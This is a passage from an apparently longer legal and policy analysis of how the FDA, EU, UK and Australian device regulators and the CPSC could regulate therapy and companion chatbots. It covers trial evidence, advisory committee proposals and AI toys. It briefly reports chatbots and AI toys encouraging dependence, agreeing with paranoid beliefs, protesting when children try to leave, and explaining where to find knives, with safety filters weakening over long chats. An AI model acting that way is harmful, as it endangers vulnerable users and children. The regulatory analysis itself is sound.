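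After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points among Therabot users with depression and by 2.63 points among those on the waitlist. The scores come from the PHQ-9, a nine-question form with a scale of 0 to 27. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms, and the differences persisted at eight weeks. The widely reported 51 percent reduction in depressive symptoms is the change among Therabot users alone. It doesn't account for the improvement in the waitlist group, which was more than two-fifths as large in points.

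The remaining difference of 3.5 points is large for a mental health treatment, but we can't tell how much of it comes from therapy and how much from the novelty of talking to a chatbot or from the comparison group knowing they were on a waitlist. The trial was also short, and Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored all messages in near real time and intervened when necessary, which a company with a million users would struggle to do.

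The result also does not carry over to ChatGPT. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, and those models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Therabot worked only after experts had written its training conversations by hand. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She and Jacobson could both accept the trial's figures and still disagree about whether a waitlist comparison is good enough, and the FDA's advisers were closer to Trainum on that question.

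### The chatbot put to the advisers

The Digital Health Advisory Committee consists of outside experts whose advice does not bind the FDA. At the November meeting, the agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a product built on a large language model that imitates conversation with a human therapist. It would treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and older who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario is tearful under growing stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software.

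Members thought such a product could reach people in rural areas, shorten waits and detect earlier when someone needs more care. They worried that it might miss signs of danger, invent advice or encourage overuse, and that its performance might drift as the model or its users changed.

The committee wanted trials conducted before sale to use a stronger comparison than a waitlist. It also asked developers to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. It wanted trials to measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 depression scores, and to count how often the chatbot fails to recognize a crisis. Members favored having clinicians supervise the product at first, then loosening that supervision in steps.

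A clinician would examine the patient before prescribing, partly to rule out physical causes such as a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. The app might have a single button for reaching emergency help. After launch, the company would track symptoms, drift and signs of excessive use, keep the prescriber informed and make sure the product was not used for untested purposes.

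Committee members wanted the label to tell users that they were talking to an AI, what the product was for, what it cost and how the company would use their data. They also wanted it to warn against overuse and explain how the company had shown that the product worked. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that warnings would help much, because patients who avoid therapy, like the FDA's imaginary patient, are unlikely to heed them. Tom Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, argued that reminders could not overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and that regulators might have to limit what these systems may do.

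The FDA then asked about versions with less supervision, and about younger patients.

| Version | Members' main worry | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for adults with a diagnosis | People without the diagnosis will use it | Mild depression only, results as good as under supervision, and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | It will miss another illness or a risk of suicide | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or call for help |
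| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | Diagnostic errors will multiply | Years of further research and a very high standard of evidence |
| Prescription, for patients aged 21 and younger | Developing brains and heavy screen use | Large pediatric trials, designs for each age group and continuous clinical oversight |

The committee considered the version for several conditions the riskiest of the over-the-counter products. But it is also the closest to how people use chatbots now, since someone who feels low rarely has a single confirmed diagnosis. Jacobson warned the FDA against rigid rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, because mental disorders so often occur together. The committee answered that covering more disorders creates more ways to get a diagnosis wrong. Zuckerman said that even the mildest version, a product limited to mild depression,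 will be used in severe cases, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

Nine months later the FDA released a discussion paper on all generative AI devices, not only those for mental health. Its risk grid has two scales, one of which sorts software into four levels of activity: giving information, directing the user toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Both of the following are only advice, but telling someone to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks as low risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room ranks as high risk, according to Innolitics.

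The FDA would judge how directive a therapy chatbot's output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. It would look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do. Sending everyone to the emergency room would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether products for patients are riskier than products for professionals, because patients are less able to check an answer.

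The consequences scale fits some psychological harms poorly because it covers only reliance on an incorrect output, such as advice to stop taking lithium. A patient may become dependent on a chatbot after months of kind and accurate replies without ever receiving an incorrect output.

The FDA proposes to evaluate a device somewhat as the medical profession evaluates doctors. The first step is benchmarking, a set of standardized tests that involve no patients. The tests cover ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, expressing uncertainty and handling different dialects. The company would test the product in the form users will get, because safeguards and instructions can change how the underlying model behaves.

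Clinical confirmation comes next, because good test scores may not predict performance with real patients. The FDA lists five methods. A company can run the device on past patients' data, or run it alongside real care without affecting that care, which developers call shadow deployment. The company can also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge how the device handles real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomized trial. The agency said it might not always require a prospective study.

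That flexibility makes the most sense for software that gives answers. For example, a panel of doctors can judge whether a device correctly estimated the urgency of a symptom. But psychologists might approve of all of a therapy chatbot's replies even if its patients remained as depressed as before, and only a study that follows patients can detect that. Covington concluded that the FDA did not intend to create a separate standard of proof for generative AI. If so, the case for a sham-controlled trial of a depression chatbot is as strong as it was in 2025.

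The most contested idea is to require less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a company repeats the benchmarks regularly, has clinicians review samples of real conversations and watches for drift. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version of a product and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted from a study.

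Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen rejected this approach at the 2025 meeting, arguing that the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later, and that companies should deal with drift before approval. His objection is especially strong for psychological harm, because monitoring can detect a suicide only after it has happened. But Zuckerman cautioned at the same meeting that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, and Leo Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT called for oversight throughout a product's life instead of a one-time review. A strict premarket trial therefore doesn't remove the need for monitoring.

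A further complication is that many therapy chatbots will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company builds and updates. A chatbot maker could prepare for some changes with a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees to specified changes in advance. That helps less when the model's developer changes it without telling anyone. The FDA therefore suggested voluntary foundation model master files. A developer would confidentially give the agency details such as the model's training data, known failures in health care and promises to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission.

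A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledged that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to hundreds of millions of people gains little by helping a small therapy company through review.

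The paper leaves open how much of this the FDA has legal authority to require. Lenz thought the proposals for design and premarket testing fit existing processes, while those for monitoring after sale might need new authority. She also recalled that earlier FDA guidance had allowed postmarket data to fill gaps in premarket evidence, but that in her experience the agency had been reluctant to accept that substitution in practice. If Congress does not act, the FDA could end up accepting weaker evidence before sale without firm authority to require stronger monitoring afterward.

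RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported using the grid to plan evidence but opposed using it to assign devices to classes or review routes. It preferred tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", and asked the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier just because patients use it. Final rules may be years away. Covington noted that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance took years to follow.

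### Does costly proof reward silence?

A company can avoid all of this by making no medical claim and staying within the wellness exclusion or the FDA's wellness policy. Critics of the system argue that it therefore punishes honesty, since the company that tests its product bears the cost of a trial while a rival with similar software sells "emotional support" at once. A company has a financial reason to seek authorization only if

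p × (R_medical − R_wellness) > C

Here p is the chance of success, R_medical and R_wellness are what the company would earn with and without the medical claim, and C is the cost of the evidence and the delay.

The usual example is Woebot, a chatbot that led users through scripted exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Woebot Health closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that the agency had not worked out how to regulate large language models, which would have made the chance of authorization hard to estimate for a newer version.

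The Woebot case supports only part of the argument. A founder has an incentive to blame a regulator, and Woebot's scripted chatbot was competing with free general-purpose ones that could talk about anything. More importantly, Woebot closed its app instead of continuing as a wellness product, so the case shows that the cost of proof can drive a company out of the market, not that it can persuade one to change its advertising.

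Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, fits the prediction better. It built a model specifically for psychology and sells Ash for stress and relationship problems. Its representative told the committee that Ash repeatedly reminds users that it cannot diagnose them, and asked the FDA to confirm that such products are low risk. Outsiders cannot know whether Slingshot would have sought authorization if trials were cheaper.

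A medical claim can also bring in revenue. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to cover prescription apps with FDA clearance and do not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. But Pear Therapeutics, which sold FDA-authorized apps for addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay.

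The FDA's proposed trade would lower C by making proof cheaper, but patients would then learn less from an authorization. Better insurance coverage would raise R_medical without weakening the evidence. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, which would make it harder to earn R_wellness. The Chamber warned about the grid that sharp category lines encourage manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. That warning applies here too, because the line between wellness and treatment is the sharpest one a chatbot maker faces.

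OpenAI and Character Technologies, two of the largest chatbot companies, built their products for purposes other than treating depression, and people turned to them for help with it anyway. The cost of trials therefore doesn't explain very well why these companies don't claim to treat depression. Making authorization cheaper might bring more therapy chatbots like Therabot to the FDA, but it would give the makers of general-purpose and companion chatbots little reason to apply.

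## Medical-device law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

A company that makes no medical claims can usually avoid FDA regulation. It can try the same approach in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, where medical-device law also starts from the maker's intended purpose for a product. But officials there differ in how much weight they give to what the software does and how people use it.

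### The European Union

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a listed medical purpose, such as the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease" or the investigation or modification of a physiological process. Article 2 defines intended purpose as the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material or statements, and in its clinical evaluation. This definition mentions only what the maker has written or said, whereas US officials can also consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

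The regulation's preamble adds that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care, and that software for lifestyle and well-being is not one either. Makers of general-purpose chatbots can therefore cite the first exclusion, and makers of companion chatbots the second.

The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2012, in *Brain Products v BioSemi*. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded the electrical activity of the human brain and said that it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that the equipment was still a medical device, because the legal definition includes products for investigating a physiological process. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case arose under an older directive, but the same reasoning would make it hard to call a chatbot a medical device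 just because it affects people's moods.

Unless a language model has a clear medical purpose, its status under EU device law is unclear, according to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025). An application that a company builds on a language model to treat patients qualifies as a device. If it is in Class IIa or higher, it also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

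EU law has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers first judge whether their software is a device and, if so, which class it is in. They can certify a Class I device themselves, but from Class IIa upward they need approval from a notified body, an organization that a national authority appoints to check devices before sale.

Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of most software. Software is in Class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that Rule 11 does not otherwise cover is in Class I.

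The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers the EU rules in its guidance because they apply in Northern Ireland. According to its *Digital Mental Health Technology*, almost all mental health software devices will be at least Class IIa, because the rule's wording about information for decisions fits such software in general. A maker might argue instead that a chatbot which treats depression by talking belongs in Class I because it gives nobody information for a decision.

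A therapy chatbot could well end up in Class III, because a suicidal user may die if it wrongly classifies them as able to wait for help. Rule 22 also places a therapeutic device in Class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient, as in an automated defibrillator. A chatbot that assesses how depressed a user is and adjusts the therapy by itself works in much the same way.

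Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the maker collects and assesses clinical data on safety and performance and keeps the results up to date after sale. For a Class III device, the maker must normally run its own clinical study. In the lower classes, it may rely on data about an equivalent product if it can prove the equivalence. The first maker of a therapy chatbot built on a language model would struggle to prove equivalence, for the same reasons it would struggle to find a predicate in the United States.

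### The two British questions

Great Britain still applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which give effect to older EU directives. The MHRA wrote its guidance on mental health software with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). Such software is a medical device only if officials find that it has a medical purpose and does enough with data.

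To have a medical purpose, a product must perform a clinical task that addresses a clinical condition or symptom. The tasks in the guidance range from screening and tracking to psychoeducation, and its examples of treatment include an "AI therapist". An app that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not, because what it monitors is not a clinical condition or symptom.

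A product for "low mood" or worrying that names no illness still has a medical purpose if people could infer that it is also for users whose symptoms a clinician could diagnose. The MHRA lists three signs of this: the maker's advertising suggests it, an NHS service uses or recommends the product, or the product includes a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and lets people continue whatever their score. An app that turned away high scorers would avoid the third sign.

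In the MHRA's examples, whether a product is medical depends on how its maker describes it. A product for poor sleep below the clinical level is a wellness product, but it becomes medical if the maker also says that it helps with insomnia disorder or that better sleep can prevent depression. A product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" has a medical purpose because its users have a diagnosed condition. This is stricter than the FDA's wellness policy, under which relaxation software for people with migraines can qualify as a wellness product.

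For the question about data, the MHRA divides what software does into seven computational tasks. Four of them count as low functionality:

- storing data without changing it
- passing data on without changing or prioritizing it
- showing fixed content, like chapters in a book
- doing a calculation that a typical user can easily check

The other three functions, which are giving interactive or personalized output, doing calculations that users cannot easily check, and processing data with AI, count as high functionality. Software that only carries messages between a user and a human coach has low functionality, but it has high functionality if an "AI coach / companion / therapist" writes the replies. Even a generative chatbot that only asks new users for their name, date of birth and symptoms counts as high functionality.

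Every chatbot built on a language model therefore meets the data requirement, and only its purpose remains in dispute. The word "companion" in the MHRA's example means that companion chatbots do enough with data to be devices, but they are devices only if they also have a medical purpose.

The British classes are more lenient than the European ones. Software that allows direct diagnosis is in Class IIa, and an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put a product used by the public in that class. The rule on therapeutic devices covers only those that deliver energy to the body, which a text chatbot does not do. A chatbot that treats depression without diagnosing it would therefore fall into Class I, the default for active devices, and its maker could certify it without outside approval. The same chatbot would be at least Class IIa in Northern Ireland. Many app stores treat the UK as a single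 market, so a maker who sells through them has to comply with both the British and the European rules.

The MHRA ties clinical evidence to a product's stated purpose, so the purpose and functions a maker tests in its studies should match those of the product people will use. If a study shows that the product is unsuitable for some group, the maker must change the product's description. A maker that places diagnostic software in Class I, on the ground that clinicians do not treat the output as decisive, needs evidence of this before sale and must keep checking afterward. NICE may also review products intended for the NHS.

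The MHRA has so far been cautious about chatbots that people use for support. In November 2026 it cited research suggesting that 37 percent of adults had turned to an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Device law may cover only some of these products, according to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which developers and officials work out together how to evaluate new products. In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA's project on mental health technology runs until autumn 2028, so detailed rules for these products may take a while.

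### Australia's exclusion for mental health tools

In Australia the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. A supplier must enter a device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it, unless an exclusion or exemption applies. Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Clayton Utz, write in *Healthcare software* that officials determine the intended purpose from technical documentation, labels, instructions and marketing.

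Software devices range from Class I to Class III, generally depending on how serious the condition is and whether a clinician or a consumer will use the product. Software that predicts the course of an illness is in a low-risk class and needs no independent assessment before sale. The TGA considered changing this in its review of AI regulation but decided to wait. Makers of devices in every class must hold evidence that the device meets the "essential principles" of safety and performance. For AI, this includes information on training data, testing and clinical validation.

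Since 2021 Australia has excluded 15 kinds of software from these requirements, including certain digital mental health tools. An excluded tool may diagnose a mental disorder without any TGA assessment. In the TGA's worked examples, exclusion depends on whether the tool shows that its algorithm follows an established clinical practice guideline. A website that diagnoses depression and suggests therapy without disclosing the basis for the treatment remains regulated.

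Another example is an app that diagnoses mental health conditions, displays psychiatrists' guidelines and also diagnoses heart disease. The TGA would regulate the diagnosis of heart disease but not the psychiatric function. A maker could hardly use the exclusion for a chatbot built on a language model, because the chatbot generates a new reply each time and nobody can show in advance that every reply will follow a guideline.

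The TGA created the exclusion to avoid duplicating national standards for digital mental health. Gabrielle Harradine of the TGA explained in a July 2026 presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, that those standards are voluntary and apply to services rather than products. According to Harradine, only a few tools meet all the exclusion's criteria, yet people in the field still believe it covers every mental health tool.

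The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded a year earlier that the exclusion was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review. The agency has since set up a group of 20 experts and surveyed users. Its *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2026) received only 121 replies, so the results are a rough guide at best. Of the consumers, 78 percent wanted someone to check tools before the public could use them, and 16 professionals reported seeing or experiencing an adverse event.

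In July 2026 the TGA still planned to develop options for changing or removing the exclusion and consult the public on them. It was also surveying accredited service providers until early August. In late October it listed the exclusion as current. Removing the exclusion might change little in law for chatbots, because so few could meet its conditions, but it would end the belief that mental health software is exempt.

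### Chatbots that outgrow their stated purpose

Of the three regulators, the TGA has gone furthest on general-purpose chatbots. Its web page about AI gives the example of a developer who releases a language model to provide consumers with general information, and later discovers that people are using it for health advice, including diagnoses and treatment strategies. The TGA says the developer must either add controls that stop the model from giving such advice, or withdraw the product and seek approval for the new purpose.

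Taken literally, this would apply to every large general-purpose chatbot in Australia, because their makers know that people ask about symptoms and treatments. But in July 2026 the TGA was still scoping its review of chatbots. Harradine said the aim was to identify suppliers, tell them about their obligations, and have them either remove medical functions or enter the product in the register.

Harradine's evidence for the review mostly concerned physical medicine. It included a finding that a chatbot had told users to stay home or book a routine appointment in 51.6 percent of cases that needed immediate hospital care. The safety concerns did not include dependence or delusions.

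The TGA's treatment of digital scribes gives some idea of how it might treat chatbots. These programs record a consultation and write the clinician's notes, which their developers say is their only purpose. Clinicians reported that scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments that nobody had mentioned. The TGA concluded that this function indicated that the scribes were medical devices, despite their developers' claims, and that companies might be supplying them illegally.

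In August 2026, after a year of talks with suppliers, the TGA official Tracey Duffy announced that the agency was moving to compliance action against unapproved AI scribes that operated as medical devices (The Medical Republic, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, 2026). She said the TGA planned no new legislation because the existing rules were flexible enough. The agency can issue warnings and fines, seek injunctions and civil penalties, and pursue criminal prosecution. It starts with voluntary compliance and sets priorities partly by the severity of harm and the number of people affected. A widely used chatbot would rank high on the number of people affected, but companies have had far less notice about chatbots than the year they had about scribes.

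### When the maker disclaims medical use

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and states that it is not for treating any illness, but the chatbot asks users the PHQ-9 questions, tells them how depressed they seem and leads them through cognitive behavioral exercises. Whether it is a medical device depends on what evidence officials use to determine its purpose.

| Place | Main evidence of purpose | Effect of uses the maker did not advertise | Likely class of a therapy chatbot |
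|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claims, design and circumstances of sale | Can support a finding of intent, but weak on its own | Probably Class II, after a De Novo request |
| European Union | The maker's labels, instructions, promotion and clinical evaluation | Little, under the definition | At least IIa |
| Great Britain | Labels, instructions, promotion and technical documentation, with actual use as a check | Can imply a medical purpose, in the MHRA's view | I, or IIa if it diagnoses |
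| Australia | Technical documentation, labels, instructions and marketing | The maker must prevent them or seek approval, in the TGA's view | Depends on the condition and the user |

The company's disclaimer protects it most in the EU, because the legal definition there depends heavily on what the maker says about the product. The disclaimer would still fail if the company's advertising contradicted it. An advertisement that promised relief from depression would be evidence of a medical purpose in all four jurisdictions. The US test gives officials more discretion, since they could cite the questionnaire and the exercises as design features that serve a medical use.

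British officials could infer a medical purpose from the PHQ-9 alone, if the company let people with any score continue. In a similar example from the MHRA, a maker advertises its product for well-being but also promotes it on social media as reducing the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The MHRA says the maker should either treat the product as a medical device or remove the suggestions of a medical purpose and make sure nobody uses it for one. A company with a small app might be able to prevent medical use, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users could not control what they all do with it.

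The TGA's position would probably also make the companion chatbot a device, because telling users how depressed they are and recommending exercises is close to the diagnoses and treatment strategies in its example. But both regulators may be interpreting the law too broadly. The British regulations define intended purpose by the maker's labels, instructions and promotional material, and Australian officials rely on similar documents. A company could argue in court that doctors' recommendations and users' habits do not establish its product's intended purpose. The regulator would have a better case if the maker had built the therapeutic feature itself, as with the scribes that proposed diagnoses.

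In Britain and Australia, a maker can also comply by removing a product's medical function instead of proving that it works. The companion company could delete the questionnaire and exercises. Users would lose features that might have helped them or revealed a crisis, and the company would still have no duty under device law to test whether the remaining conversations fostered dependence.

If a chatbot only listens, flatters and asks the user to come back tomorrow, the case for calling it a medical device is weak in all four jurisdictions, even if the user comes to depend on it more than on any therapy app. It performs no clinical task under the British test, and it gives none of the health advice in the Australian example.

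## The CPSC and the limit to physical injury

A companion chatbot that makes no medical claims is probably not a medical device, so the next US agency to consider is the CPSC. Its jurisdiction requires a consumer product and a risk of injury, not a medical purpose, but chatbots don't clearly meet either requirement.

### Is an app an "article"?

The CPSC gets most of its powers from the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a business produces or distributes for consumers to buy, use or enjoy at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". A chatbot isn't excluded just because it's free. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the words about personal use cover goods that people lease or receive as promotional gifts.

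The harder word is "article", which the Act does not define. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia has interpreted it as "a distinct article of commerce". Courts read the definition of a consumer product broadly because Congress wanted to protect people from unsafe goods. The CPSC could argue that a chatbot app, with its own name and app store page, is as distinct an article as a board game.

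The rest of the Act suggests that Congress had physical objects in mind. The CPSC can order a company to notify everyone who transports, stores or handles a product. A court can seize a dangerous product in the district where officials find it, under procedures that resemble those for seizing a ship. Buyers may get a replacement or a refund. ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on its maker's servers, and the user receives only text. These provisions don't expressly exclude software, but together they make it more likely that a court would limit "article" to tangible goods.

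The CPSC has a stronger case for regulating software inside a physical product, because the definition of a consumer product includes component parts. The CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) concluded that the agency has authority over consumer products with AI built into them, although no statute directs or authorizes it to regulate AI applications specifically. This was a staff report that the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted. The staff were worried about products that change after sale, and proposed checking whether each new version of a system that learns is still safe.

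It seems strained to extend this reasoning by calling a chatbot app a component of the phone it runs on when the model is in a data center and the user, not the phone's manufacturer, installed the app.

### The Garcia ruling

A court has treated a chatbot app as a product under product liability law, which is separate from the law the CPSC enforces. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

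The ruling does not bind the CPSC, which was not a party. It was a preliminary decision by a trial court, and other judges can disagree with it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the point. More importantly, Conway was applying tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, in which judges have largely developed the meaning of "product". The CPSC has only the authority Congress gave it over an "article".

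Conway's distinction between design and expression could still help a future commission. An order to add an age check would be easier to defend than an order about what an imaginary character may say.

### What Feldman excluded

If a chatbot were an article, it would also have to pose a "risk of injury" for the CPSC to regulate it. Congress defined this as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness".

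Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, interprets the definition narrowly. In a February 13, 2026 reply to three senators who had asked about AI toys, he wrote that the agency is neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), an article on the legal blog Retail Consumer Products Law. Three days later he repeated this position in a speech at Toy Fair, a trade show, which the agency published as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). He said that injury had "always meant physical injury" throughout the agency's history, and that the CPSC was "not a content regulator".

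Feldman also argued in the speech that the CPSC can evaluate physical harm only if it is "proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

This part of the speech matters most when a user dies by suicide after using a chatbot. The death is a physical harm, so the exclusion of psychological harm does not cover it. But the chatbot only supplied words, which the user then acted on. Courts have often, though not always, treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation. Under Feldman's test, the CPSC could decline to investigate even if chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the user to die.

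The word "operation" is slightly ambiguous. A chatbot operates by producing text, so a family's lawyer could argue that its operation caused the death. That argument fails if Feldman meant physical operation, as the remark about content suggests.

### The case for a wider reading

The statutory definition does not contain the word "physical". Suicide is a death, and doctors regard major depression and psychosis as illnesses. Lawyers often use "personal injury" more broadly than "bodily injury", and Congress could have chosen the narrower term if it wanted to exclude psychological harm. On this reading, the CPSC could consider a chatbot that leads some users to suicide or psychosis. Loneliness or mild dependence would be harder to include, because the Act covers illness only if it is serious or frequent.

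The definition also doesn't include Feldman's causation test. Congress told the agency to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury "associated with" consumer products, a looser connection than proximate cause. The CPSC also acts on injuries that depend on what the user does, such as burns from a button battery that a child swallows. But the battery then injures the child directly, whereas a chatbot's text affects only people who can read it.

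The agency's past practice supports Feldman's position. The Congressional Research Service described the agency's work with examples such as cribs, lawn mowers, carbon monoxide poisoning and flame retardants, all of which concern bodily harm. The CPSC could recall a picture book for a toxic coating, but probably not for a story that gives children nightmares.

That history matters in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges now decide the best meaning themselves, but they may respect an interpretation that an agency adopted early and has held consistently. A future commission that claimed power over psychological harm would get no deference and would have to justify departing from fifty years of practice.

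*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is a further obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a new power of great economic and political significance. Makers of general-purpose chatbots would surely argue that regulating their products' conversations is such a power. That argument would be much weaker against a rule that covered only talking teddy bears.

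But *Loper Bright* also means that a court need not accept Feldman's interpretation. Anyone may petition the CPSC for a safety rule, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within a reasonable time and give its reasons. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court overturned an agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, partly because the agency had wrongly said that it lacked authority. A consumer group could bring a similar case about chatbots. The group would have a respectable argument about suicide and diagnosable illness, but if the chatbot were an online service, it would probably lose because of the word "article". Even if the group won, the CPSC might only have to reconsider the petition.

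### What the CPSC could order

If the CPSC had jurisdiction over a chatbot, the duty to report might be its most useful tool. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must inform the agency immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". A toaster company usually learns about a fire from a customer's complaint, but a chatbot company could discover a danger much earlier because it may have the whole conversation on its servers.

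A substantial product hazard is a defect, or a failure to comply with a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The CPSC has no safety rule for chatbots, so it would have to prove a defect. It could consider the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk.

The CPSC's regulations use a knife to explain what a defect is. The sharpness of the blade can cause serious injury, but it is not a defect, because a knife must be sharp to be useful. A chatbot maker could similarly argue that warm replies and memory of past conversations make a chatbot useful. The maker would struggle to argue this about agreeing with a user's paranoid beliefs, because that doesn't make the chatbot more useful.

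After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a hazardous product, warn the public, and repair it, replace it or refund the price. The agency does not have to weigh the order's costs against its benefits. Repair suits software well, but a refund means little to someone who uses a free chatbot. The agency negotiates most recalls because a company can demand a hearing and then challenge the order in court.

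In an emergency, the CPSC can directly ask a federal court to declare a product imminently hazardous. The agency must show an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". It rarely uses this power, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A safety rule for all chatbots would be much harder to achieve than a recall of one. The Act permits performance requirements, such as a minimum score on a test of recognizing suicidal messages, and requirements for warnings or instructions. Before issuing a rule, the commissioners must find that:

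- the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury and is in the public interest
- any voluntary standard that industry has adopted for the risk is inadequate, or too few companies are likely to follow it
- the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs
- no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk

To ban a product, the CPSC must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public. A court can strike down the rule if substantial evidence does not support these findings. By 2018 the CPSC had issued only about 40 safety rules and bans under the Act, most of them before Congress added more required steps in 1981.

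### AI toys

A stuffed animal with a chatbot inside is plainly an article, and it is probably the easiest AI product for the CPSC to regulate. The remaining dispute is about what counts as injury.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested AI toys two years in a row. In 2025 it tested four marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Some talked in detail about sex, advised where to find matches or knives, and acted dismayed when the user wanted to leave, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI cut off access to its service for one of the toys, a teddy bear, Retail Consumer Products Law reported.

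PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. A $120 stuffed panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives at home and explained how to light a match, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The safety filters in the panda and in a toy rabbit became less reliable as conversations continued, so a short test before sale could miss the problem. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined three AI toys and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". These tests show what the toys can tell a child, but they don't measure how often children hear such things or what happens afterward.

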